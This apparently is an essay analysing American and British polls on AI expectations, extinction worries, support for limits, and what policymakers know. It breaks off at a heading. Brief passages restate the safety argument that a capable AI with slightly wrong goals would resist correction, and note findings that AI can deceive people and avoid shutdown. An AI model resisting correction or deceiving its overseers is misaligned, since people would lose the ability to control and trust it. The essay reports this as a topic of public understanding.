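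Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing opinions of AI shape how they rate its reasoning. Their evidence is thin, because it comes largely from the reasons people gave for their scores, and anyone explaining a low score will list faults. The evidence also comes from only one pair of texts. Still, these readers judged the same page, and some overrated it on a point they could have checked in a few minutes.

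### What people have tried

About half of American adults have little direct experience of AI to judge from. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 51 percent did not use chatbots, 25 percent used them several times a week or less, and 24 percent used them daily. But *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson 2026) reports that 65 percent of adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before a May poll by Elon University. Differences in the surveys' samples and wording probably explain more of the gap than three months of growth in use. In the Elon poll, 16 percent expected that AI would never affect them significantly.

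Pew's figures also show that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* lists Google's Gemini at 24 percent, Microsoft's Copilot at 17 percent and Claude at 6 percent. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10 percent were not sure whether they did. For a large part of the public, then, AI means a chatbot that answers short questions or a paragraph at the top of a search page. Both are free, and using them doesn't show people that other AI systems can work unattended for hours.

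People who use AI at work expect more from it. Among Americans who do so regularly, 56 percent thought that AI would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks in Anthropic's survey by 2030, compared with 28 percent of those who had never used it at work and 96 percent of Anthropic's staff. Using AI may raise expectations, but people who already expect a lot of it are also more likely to take it up, and some jobs give workers more chance to see it succeed. The survey cannot separate these effects. In the Public Record survey, however, people who used AI daily at work were less likely than non-users to worry about job losses (54 percent compared with 70 percent).

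Another Anthropic survey, of about 9,700 Claude users, links people's opinions to records of how they used the product. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, according to The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work*. Users who handed more work to Claude expected it to take on a larger share. Workers with at least 15 years' experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than first-year workers did, by about 10 percentage points. This may be because junior work is easier for AI, or because experienced people notice more of its mistakes.

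Claude users are a small and unusually enthusiastic group, and some reports have exaggerated how much they think AI can do. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* gives figures that do not support its headline. A third of respondents said AI could handle 30 to 60 percent of their tasks, 14 percent said 60 to 90 percent, and about 4 percent said it could do their whole job. So about half think AI can do at least 30 percent of their tasks, and fewer must think it can do half or more.

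Using free or older tools plausibly lowers people's expectations of AI, but none of this shows by how much. Denise's chatbot drafts polite replies to customers and sometimes gets the price of a boiler wrong, so she would naturally picture AI in 2030 as the same thing with fewer mistakes. An Anthropic engineer who leaves agents running overnight starts with a different picture of what AI can do.

### Beliefs compared with measurements

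Studies that measure what AI does have found that people both overestimate and underestimate it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people expect AI to help more with easy tasks than it does. The researchers wrote 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, that a person can finish in under five minutes. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks while the researchers timed them. The three studies had 2,691 participants in total.

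On average, people predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, which is small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest versions of the tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. People predicted well how long they would take without AI, but with it they took twice as long as they expected, partly because writing a request took longer than reading the reply.

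Practice with AI did not correct the mistake. In their third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5 percent of further easy tasks, compared with 27.7 percent in the other group, and were more likely to think it was faster. People also used AI more often than others predicted, on 47 percent of tasks compared with a predicted 33 percent.

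This is an error about convenience, since the chatbot can add 27 and 56. Yu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI help unexpectedly slowed professional programmers down by 19 percent. That experiment used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so the result is more useful as a warning about trusting one's own sense of speed than as an estimate of what programmers gain now.

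The public seems to underestimate AI's progress on long, difficult work. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks at a given success rate. The public's median answer was 2037, eleven years away, although one model could already complete tasks of about three hours at that rate. Probably few respondents had thought about software tasks in these terms before, and many may have picked a date that merely sounded cautious.

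## How worried is the public, and about which risks?

Americans expect slower AI progress than experts do, but they are also unhappier about it. The five surveys that Roser compared ask about this in different ways. Pew asks about concern and excitement, and Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm or more good. Both questions have a middle option, and in each survey only 9 percent of people gave the positive answer. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option. In March 2026, 34 percent chose good and 55 percent chose harm.

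The negative share is therefore about the same with or without a middle option (52 percent in Pew's survey), while the positive share is almost four times as high without one. The questions differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that people in the middle tend to choose the positive answer when they have to pick a side, and that the worried half holds its view fairly firmly. Strong feelings are mostly negative. In the Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

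Public concern about AI has grown quickly. When Pew first asked about it in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and the ratio is now more than five to one. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose 14 points, to 70 percent.

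People in the industry sometimes reply that the public always fears new technology. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, responded to this argument in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours. In a 1999 Pew poll, when about 40 percent of Americans used the internet, 62 percent said they liked having access to so much information. Yam called the comparison "apples and oranges", because people chose to go online but encounter AI whether or not they want to. That lack of choice is a reason to expect more resistance to AI.

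Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said so in February, while 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. YouGov (2026) put the "too fast" share at 71 percent in early May, and a few weeks later found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. These answers reflect how comfortable people are with the pace, and give little indication of how fast they think it is. The same public expects AI to reach most milestones years later than experts do, so many people must think AI is advancing too quickly while underestimating its speed.

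### How many people fear extinction?

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter to about three-quarters. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The lowest comes from Anthropic's Public Record survey (2026), in which 27 percent worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the lowest share for any of the survey's 20 harms, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

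Three other polls fall in between. One is the ABC News and Washington Post poll in which a third of people saw a high risk. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 and found that 18 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race, while 38 percent were not concerned and 18 percent were not sure. Politico commissioned an online poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

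| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in Blaze Media | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |
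| Public Record, in The Decoder | November–December 2025 | Worried about rogue AI, on a list of 20 harms | 27% |

Question format explains much of the gap between 73 and 27 percent. Quinnipiac named one danger and asked how concerned people were about it. Anthropic showed people 20 possible harms, asked them to mark each one that concerned them personally, and then asked how worried they were. They could mark as many as they liked, so choosing job loss didn't rule out rogue AI. But people reading a long list mark what they already worry about and skip the rest, and Anthropic counted as worried only those who said they were at least somewhat worried. Denise, the invented office manager, would honestly mark job losses and misinformation and skip rogue AI, and would just as honestly say she was somewhat concerned if an interviewer asked her directly about human survival.

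The two questions also describe different dangers. People who fear only that humans will misuse AI can answer yes to Quinnipiac's question, because misuse could threaten human survival. The Public Record's question described only an AI that turns on people.

Timing probably matters too. Shortly before the September polls, current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. YouGov's spring question also asked about extinction alone, and only 45 percent were concerned. But YouGov asked about AI that "will" end the human race, rather than AI that "could potentially" threaten it, and let people say they were not sure. These polls cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of the wording.

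Read literally, Politico's result means that about one American in six is more pessimistic than most of the EA leaders who met in February 2026, whose median estimate was 25 percent for extinction and permanent disempowerment combined. Some respondents may hold that view, but others probably chose the strongest answer to show alarm, and a few may have clicked without reading. Press summaries make such answers even less clear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in its subheading that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", but only 26 percent chose that answer and the rest of the two-thirds chose something stronger.

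### Which risks come first?

In the Public Record, 64 percent of Americans worried about job loss, 56 percent about cognitive dependency (people relying on AI until they can no longer think for themselves) and 52 percent about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. Job loss was the most common worry among both Democrats and Republicans and in every state, ranging from 71 percent in Iowa to 57 percent in Mississippi.

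This ranking depends on which risks a survey lists. In its spring survey, YouGov asked each respondent about ten risks drawn at random from a list of 15. Misleading deepfakes came first, with 63 percent very concerned, followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making and the spread of political propaganda. The replacement of human jobs came eleventh, at 45 percent, and would be eighth if "somewhat concerned" answers were included. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24 percent named blackouts and 21 percent named job loss. Job loss is therefore the public's top fear about AI on Anthropic's list, but not on the other two.

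Extinction ranks low whichever format pollsters use. Between 65 and 81 percent of YouGov's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about each of the 15 risks, including biased algorithms and less face-to-face contact, but only 45 percent said the same about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73 percent is less notable given that large majorities say they are concerned about almost any harm from AI that a pollster names.

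People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University Poll made respondents choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News found the same order in September, and in the Public Record more people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI going rogue. The EA community is closer to the public here than it looks, since in February its leaders were also more eager to add resources for preventing human power grabs than for preventing AI takeover.

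The risk on YouGov's list closest to loss of control is a decline of human oversight in decision-making, and 57 percent of respondents were very concerned about it. They may have been thinking of software that rejects an insurance claim rather than a system that nobody can shut down. Either way, many people who would not mark "rogue AI" on a list seem to want humans to stay in charge.

### Worry about other people

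Americans are more pessimistic about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In YouGov's survey, 46 percent expected AI to have negative effects on society and 31 percent expected positive ones, but 28 percent expected negative effects on their own lives and 31 percent expected positive ones.

The same thing happens with jobs. Sixty-four percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among people with jobs, 41 percent expected fewer in their own industry, and 36 percent were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Only 2 percent of respondents said they had already lost work or wages because of AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier but still far below the 64 percent who expect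 AI to reduce jobs nationally.

Fear of cognitive dependency also seems to be mostly about others, or about the future. In the Public Record, about a fifth of the people who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it. Many may have children in mind. Yam told Wiblin about a schoolteacher who wrote, in answer to an open-ended Pew question, that AI was slowly taking over curiosity, critical thinking and creativity, and that adults who remember life without it must pass these on.

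### Does AI decide votes?

When pollsters ask what matters most, people rarely think of worries about others or about the future. In the monthly figures Gallup (2026) released in May, the share of Americans who named the advancement of computers and technology as the country's most important problem never rose above 1 percent in seven months, and was below half a percent in five. In September, the month of the extinction warnings, it was 1 percent.

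A question about elections gave a similar result. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters which issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Twenty-nine percent gave an answer about the economy, 9 percent named government ethics and reform, and 7 percent named immigration. AI was not among the issues named by at least 4 percent.

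More people call AI important when a poll lists it among the issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 percent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just below abortion and gun policy. Voters could call any number of issues very important. Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important, by 54 to 34 percent.

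Congressional staff seem to have read their voters correctly. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staff, found that 6 percent put AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living. Advocates can accurately cite a poll in which 73 percent of Americans fear for human survival, but staff have good reason to doubt that those people will vote on that fear.

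Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on, are the most likely exception. Birnbaum reports that 65 percent of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In the autumn, 61 percent of voters told Pew Research Center that they disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8 percent liked them. Even Republican voters disliked such leaders by three to one. People can oppose a data centre without any view about what AI will be able to do, so this opposition is poor evidence of concern about advanced AI. It could still make AI an election issue well before fear of extinction does.

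When Daniller and colleagues asked people which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51 percent said neither. The next highest share for any of the 12 issues was 33 percent, for the budget deficit. Many people take their opinions on unfamiliar questions from their party, as The Washington Post found in 1995 when its interviewers linked President Clinton to the fictional Public Affairs Act. Americans' views on AI may therefore shift and divide along party lines once the parties take clearer positions.

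Most of these figures are American and may not apply elsewhere. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey that asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem in 2025. The United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first, so Americans weigh AI against different concerns than most of the world does. Europeans seem to share Americans' wariness of AI, though. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), surveys on both sides of the Atlantic found that people are more wary of AI than impressed by it, and distrust the executives who promote it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

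### Who worries more?

People who use AI a lot worry less about it. In the Public Record, 46 percent of those who used it daily at work worried about cognitive dependency, compared with 62 percent of those who never did. The 6 percent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm listed in the survey. These heavy users are disproportionately young, male, urban and educated, and most of them like to try new technology early, so they were probably less worried to begin with.

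Worry about AI has risen as more people have started using it, which suggests that use does not reassure them. The subtitle of the March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes use as increasing "while views on it sour". Lower worry among users also doesn't prove that they understand AI better. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a July survey of 5,154 adults, in which using AI seemed to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

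The evidence on age is mixed. In its survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent in 2025 and 27 percent in 2024. No other age group's view worsened as much in the past year. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about jobs. But CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that familiarity with AI might explain the difference. In YouGov's spring survey, 22 percent of adults under 30 said they were excited about advances in AI, compared with 5 percent of those over 65.

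Education is also linked to both more optimism about AI and more worry about it. Forty-two percent of YouGov's respondents with a college degree expected AI to affect society positively, compared with 25 percent of those without one. In the Public Record, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than people who had at most finished high school. AI can already do more of a lawyer's work than a roofer's, so a lawyer can reasonably expect AI to benefit the country and still fear for her job. The gap between the parties is smaller, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited in Pew's June survey.

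### Worry without the reasons

None of these polls asked people who fear extinction how they thought it would happen. The closest evidence is what people wrote when Pew asked them to describe the risks of AI in their own words. Yam said that a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She thought films had prepared people to fear AI long before chatbots existed, and she could not recall a film that portrayed smartphones as sinister.

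In *The Terminator*, machines set out to exterminate people. A common argument among AI safety researchers is that developers may build a very capable system whose goals differ slightly from the ones they intended, and that even without any hostility, it would have reason to resist correction, because being corrected would stop it from reaching its goals. A person can be very concerned about AI and human survival without having heard this argument, or that several companies are trying to build very capable systems, or that leaders of those companies have signed a warning about extinction.

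Denise is in this position. If a company spokesman told her that engineers can always switch a dangerous system off, she might stop worrying, because nobody has told her why that could fail. She might also stay worried, because her concern never relied on an argument he could answer. An AI safety researcher who gave Quinnipiac the same answer could reply to the spokesman and say what evidence would change their own mind.

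## Does the public know what has been proposed to limit or coordinate AI development?

Pollsters have often asked whether the public favours particular limits on AI, but rarely whether people already knew about the proposals. Respondents may therefore support a limit that they first heard about from the interviewer.

### The main proposals

A coordination mechanism is a rule or agreement meant to get several AI developers or states to show restraint together. Advocates want one because a company that slows down alone may only lose customers to a less careful rival, and a country may likewise fear falling behind its competitors.

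The mildest proposal is safety testing, in which developers or outside evaluators would check each powerful new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before its release. In the United States such testing is officially voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for early government access to top models but disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

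Under licensing, a regulator would have to approve a model before its developer could release it, or even build it, much as drug regulators approve medicines. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists it as one of three major proposals in Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none is law. In Britain, before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for a handful of companies. By the end of 2025, the government was choosing a lighter approach (Parker, *Great (public) expectations*, 2025).

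A treaty would commit rival governments to the same limits, and an international agency would check that they kept them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Governments have taken only small steps towards this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to agree to a moratorium. It lists the 2023 Bletchley Declaration among the steps taken so far. In the declaration, 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks but set no limits.

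Verified limits on computing power would give such an agency something to measure. Developers train the most capable models on huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge software. No international agreement sets such a limit yet.

The most drastic proposal is to ban superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would enforce such a ban, possibly for decades. It concedes that the treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. No government has adopted the treaty. According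 to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a milder proposal in November 2026. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

### Who has heard of any of this?

The most direct measure of awareness is from May 2024. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 44 percent of Americans said they were not aware that many leading AI labs were trying to create a superintelligence. The true share was probably higher, because the question itself revealed the fact and some people don't like to admit that something is news to them. Awareness may have grown since then, as companies have talked about superintelligence much more openly. No pollster seems to have repeated the question,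 or to have asked whether people had heard of the Statement on Superintelligence or the bills in Congress.

Other evidence suggests that few people follow these debates closely. In informal online polls by a blogger who follows AI, described in nablatheta's *My hobby*, 36 percent of American respondents could say what Sam Altman is known for, and 7 percent could do so for Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings advocates often cite. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, most respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they did not know enough to tell them apart.

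People will say they don't know when a survey gives them that option. On 12 June 2026, according to Lawfare, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. About a week later, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe. Fifty-six percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

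The same people were more willing to judge companies' motives. Asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed, 43 percent said the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves, 9 percent said mainly to protect the public, and 33 percent were not sure. Many respondents were probably judging the companies rather than the rules, because the question did not describe any of the proposals.

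What people say about superintelligence also depends on what the pollster has told them. When nablatheta described superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible, 25 percent said yes in mid-2025 and 35 percent in a later poll. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, had pollsters question 2,000 adults (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Sixty-seven percent then said it would be developed, and about half expected it within five years.

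The gap is too large to treat both figures as settled public beliefs, even though the two samples differ and predicting that something will be built isn't quite the same as calling it possible. Hearing that well-known companies are working on superhuman AI probably makes it seem more realistic, which suggests that many respondents had not known about this work.

### How many people support limits?

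Large majorities support almost every limit that pollsters describe. In Britain, García Martínez cites a YouGov poll for her organisation, ControlAI, in which 79 percent supported creating an AI regulator and 87 percent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73 percent favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence, and its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 78 percent favoured a global watchdog. ControlAI campaigns for such measures, but TechRound reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found 89 percent support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

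American results are similar. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to keep its safety and data security rules for AI, even if that slowed progress. Nine percent preferred faster progress, even if it meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Seventy-nine percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats chose keeping the rules.

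Campaigners have given the most attention to the Future of Life Institute's result on superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The 64 percent includes the 30 percent of respondents who said never. In the small EA Forum poll on AGI, 13 percent said never. A larger share of the public than of these EAs may therefore favour a permanent ban, though the two polls asked about different levels of AI.

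The most useful American poll for testing these figures is *AI Toplines* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a polling group whose surveys ControlAI also cites to legislators. It questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026. Respondents read arguments for and against many of the proposals before answering.

| What respondents were asked to support | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
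| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | Verasight, US, 2026 | 89% |
| Proof of safety before release | YouGov for ControlAI, in García Martínez, UK | 87% |
| A licensing regime | YouGov for ControlAI, UK, 2025 | 71% |
| Safety tests before release, after arguments for and against | AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | 71% |
| Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | 64% |
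| An intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety | Dupont and colleagues, US, 2024 | 59% |
| Tracking data centres and chips that could be used for advanced AI | Dupont and colleagues, US, 2024 | 53% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, when the alternative is mandatory safeguards | AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | 21% |

Verasight's 89 percent is high partly because its question had no "not sure" option. This format can produce high support even for a proposal that few people can have thought through. In the same survey, 69 percent favoured legislation to make AI companies hand 50 percent of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight told a random half of the sample that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, and support in that half was 64 percent. The five-point difference is close to what chance could produce, so naming a well-known left-wing politician changed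 the answers little.

### What happens when there is an alternative?

The bottom row of the table is the best evidence that support for a ban depends on the alternatives offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three choices that the same voters made between pairs of policies. The policies were a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe; mandatory safeguards against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control; and no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for any illegal activity.

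Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred safeguards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent and to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. The institute infers that support for the ban mostly reflects opposition to leaving AI unregulated. That seems right, so a campaigner who quotes only the 63 percent will mislead a legislator who is choosing between a ban and a licensing bill.

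The institute also asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 82 percent agreed. At least 61 percent of the sample therefore agreed without preferring the ban to safeguards. These answers can be consistent, because the safeguards option was described as stopping AI from evading human control, and voters could reasonably think that would be enough. The statement closely resembles the Statement on Superintelligence, but someone who agrees with it may have ordinary regulation in mind.

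The Future of Life Institute's survey has a similar problem, because many respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded reasonable. It asked people to rate each approach to AI separately. The three most popular were slow and heavily regulated development, regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that for software, even though drug companies must prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it and most software companies need no permission. Among people who work on AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

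Slowing AI does worse when people have to choose among measures. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, respondents chose the three measures they thought would best ensure AI develops in humanity's interest. Forty-seven percent chose legal liability for companies, 44 percent putting safety before growth, 29 percent independent watchdogs with real power, and 27 percent slowing AI development for safety. People who left slowing out of their three may still support it. But liability, the most popular choice, is much less prominent in debates about superintelligence than bans and treaties are.

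More specific questions also leave more people unsure. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 11 percent were not sure. When YouGov asked about the federal government blocking states' own AI laws, an idea Congress has argued over, 31 percent were in favour and 30 percent were not sure. The AI Policy Institute offered its respondents a middle option, letting states regulate until Congress passes a federal law. Half chose it, and only 16 percent wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

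### Does competition with China change people's minds?

Mentioning China reduces support for limits on AI more than mentioning delay does. Dupont and colleagues asked Americans whether the United States should develop AI rapidly to have the world's most powerful systems, or put responsible development first, even if that slowed it down and a country such as China overtook it. Forty-three percent chose speed and 35 percent chose responsibility. In the same poll, 59 percent had supported an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety when the question mentioned no drawbacks.

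Gallup's question also mentioned a drawback, slower development, and 80 percent still chose the rules. The polls were about a year apart and worded differently, so the whole gap between 80 and 35 percent can't be attributed to China. But respondents' explanations suggest that China mattered. Many who chose speed said America would be less safe if China or another rival got ahead.

More recently, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about working with other countries on shared safety standards. It gave them supporters' arguments about bioweapons and loss of control, and opponents' argument that adversaries such as China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Fifty-five percent were in favour and 26 percent against, the lowest support for any proposal that the institute put to voters as a simple choice between support and opposition. Republicans were in favour by 49 to 33 percent.

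This result doesn't show how much the argument about China lowered support, because every respondent read it. To measure the effect, the institute would have had to ask a random half of the sample the same question without the arguments. People may also have been reacting to the mention of foreign influence over American companies.

In Verasight's survey, more people were very concerned about AI that humans can no longer control or shut down (46 percent) than about the United States falling behind China (25 percent). A treaty with inspections that included China might therefore get more public support than shared standards among allies. Neither Dupont and colleagues nor the AI Policy Institute asked about such a treaty, although many advocates of limits on superintelligence want one.

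### Which opinions are likely to last?

Some opinions on AI are fairly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,241 Americans in February or March and again in June or July. The correlation between their first and second answers would be 1 if the answers lined up perfectly and 0 if the first didn't help predict the second. It was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country, about the same as for how often people had used AI in the past month (0.66). Answers made up on the spot would rarely be that consistent.

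The correlation was 0.55 for the construction of local data centres, and opposition to it rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, so people can change their minds quickly even about a proposal that affects their own neighbourhood. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely moved, from 65 to 68 percent. The center did not ask about licences, treaties or limits on computing power, so it is unknown whether opinions on those would be stable over four months.

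Knowing more about AI might strengthen support for limits. The Future of Life Institute gave respondents a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 72 percent wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never build superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of the lowest scorers. However, the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already followed warnings about AI would have known this, so the scores may partly reflect exposure to those warnings. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46 percent supported unrestricted development.

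## What do legislators and other policymakers know?

Legislators would have to vote for most of these limits, and officials would have to negotiate any treaty, so it matters what they know about AI. The evidence comes from people who brief them, their public statements, a few surveys and a United Nations consultation. Nobody seems to have given them a quiz like the Future of Life Institute's.

### What advocates hear in meetings

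The most direct evidence comes from people who explain AI to policymakers, because they hear what policymakers ask and get wrong. García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and judged 80 to 85 percent of them to be only somewhat familiar with AI. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In eight further meetings she saw only staff, who knew slightly more about AI than the parliamentarians they worked for.

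In remarks she recorded, one staffer said that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. A parliamentarian who had just heard about the risks replied that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. The staffer underestimated the technology, while the parliamentarian may have had a fair idea of what AI could do but trusted company boards more than their record warrants.

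García Martínez's estimate is less reliable for Parliament as a whole. She began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI and later wrote to others without an introduction. People who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI probably care more about it than those who ignore the email, so the rest of Parliament may have known even less. But some may have accepted because they felt ignorant.

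Most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met had not yet learned much about AI, but at least one cabinet minister was better informed. In February 2025, during these briefings, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

Segerie describes similar ignorance among officials in ministries and international organisations. He sorts policymakers into four levels:

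- Level 0: they know that serious people think AI poses a big problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2: they actively push for measures against that risk.
- Level 3: they are champions, who keep pushing when it costs them something or when few others will join them.

Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums fall short of even Level 0, which requires some knowledge. He also writes that his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0, which is consistent with the first estimate but would put the share at half or more. Both figures are based on his impressions rather than a count. He further estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, though he has presumably never met many of them.

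Segerie's anecdotes are easier to assess. He mentions people in charge of AI in a government who did not know what a jailbreak is (a way of wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules). He also describes meeting ministers' advisers after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it. The news helped him explain cyberattacks, but the advisers' interest went no further than that, and some asked whether it was all hype. He has a reason to stress how little others know, but one would expect specialists in AI policy to know what a jailbreak is.

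A reader of his essay proposed eight levels instead of four, and Segerie accepted them. The longer scale distinguishes between people who have never heard of existential risk from AI and people who have heard of it but don't know that serious people believe in it. It also separates private agreement from public agreement, which is useful for judging the other evidence because a confidential survey can find policymakers who agree but haven't said so publicly.

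### What members of Congress have said in public

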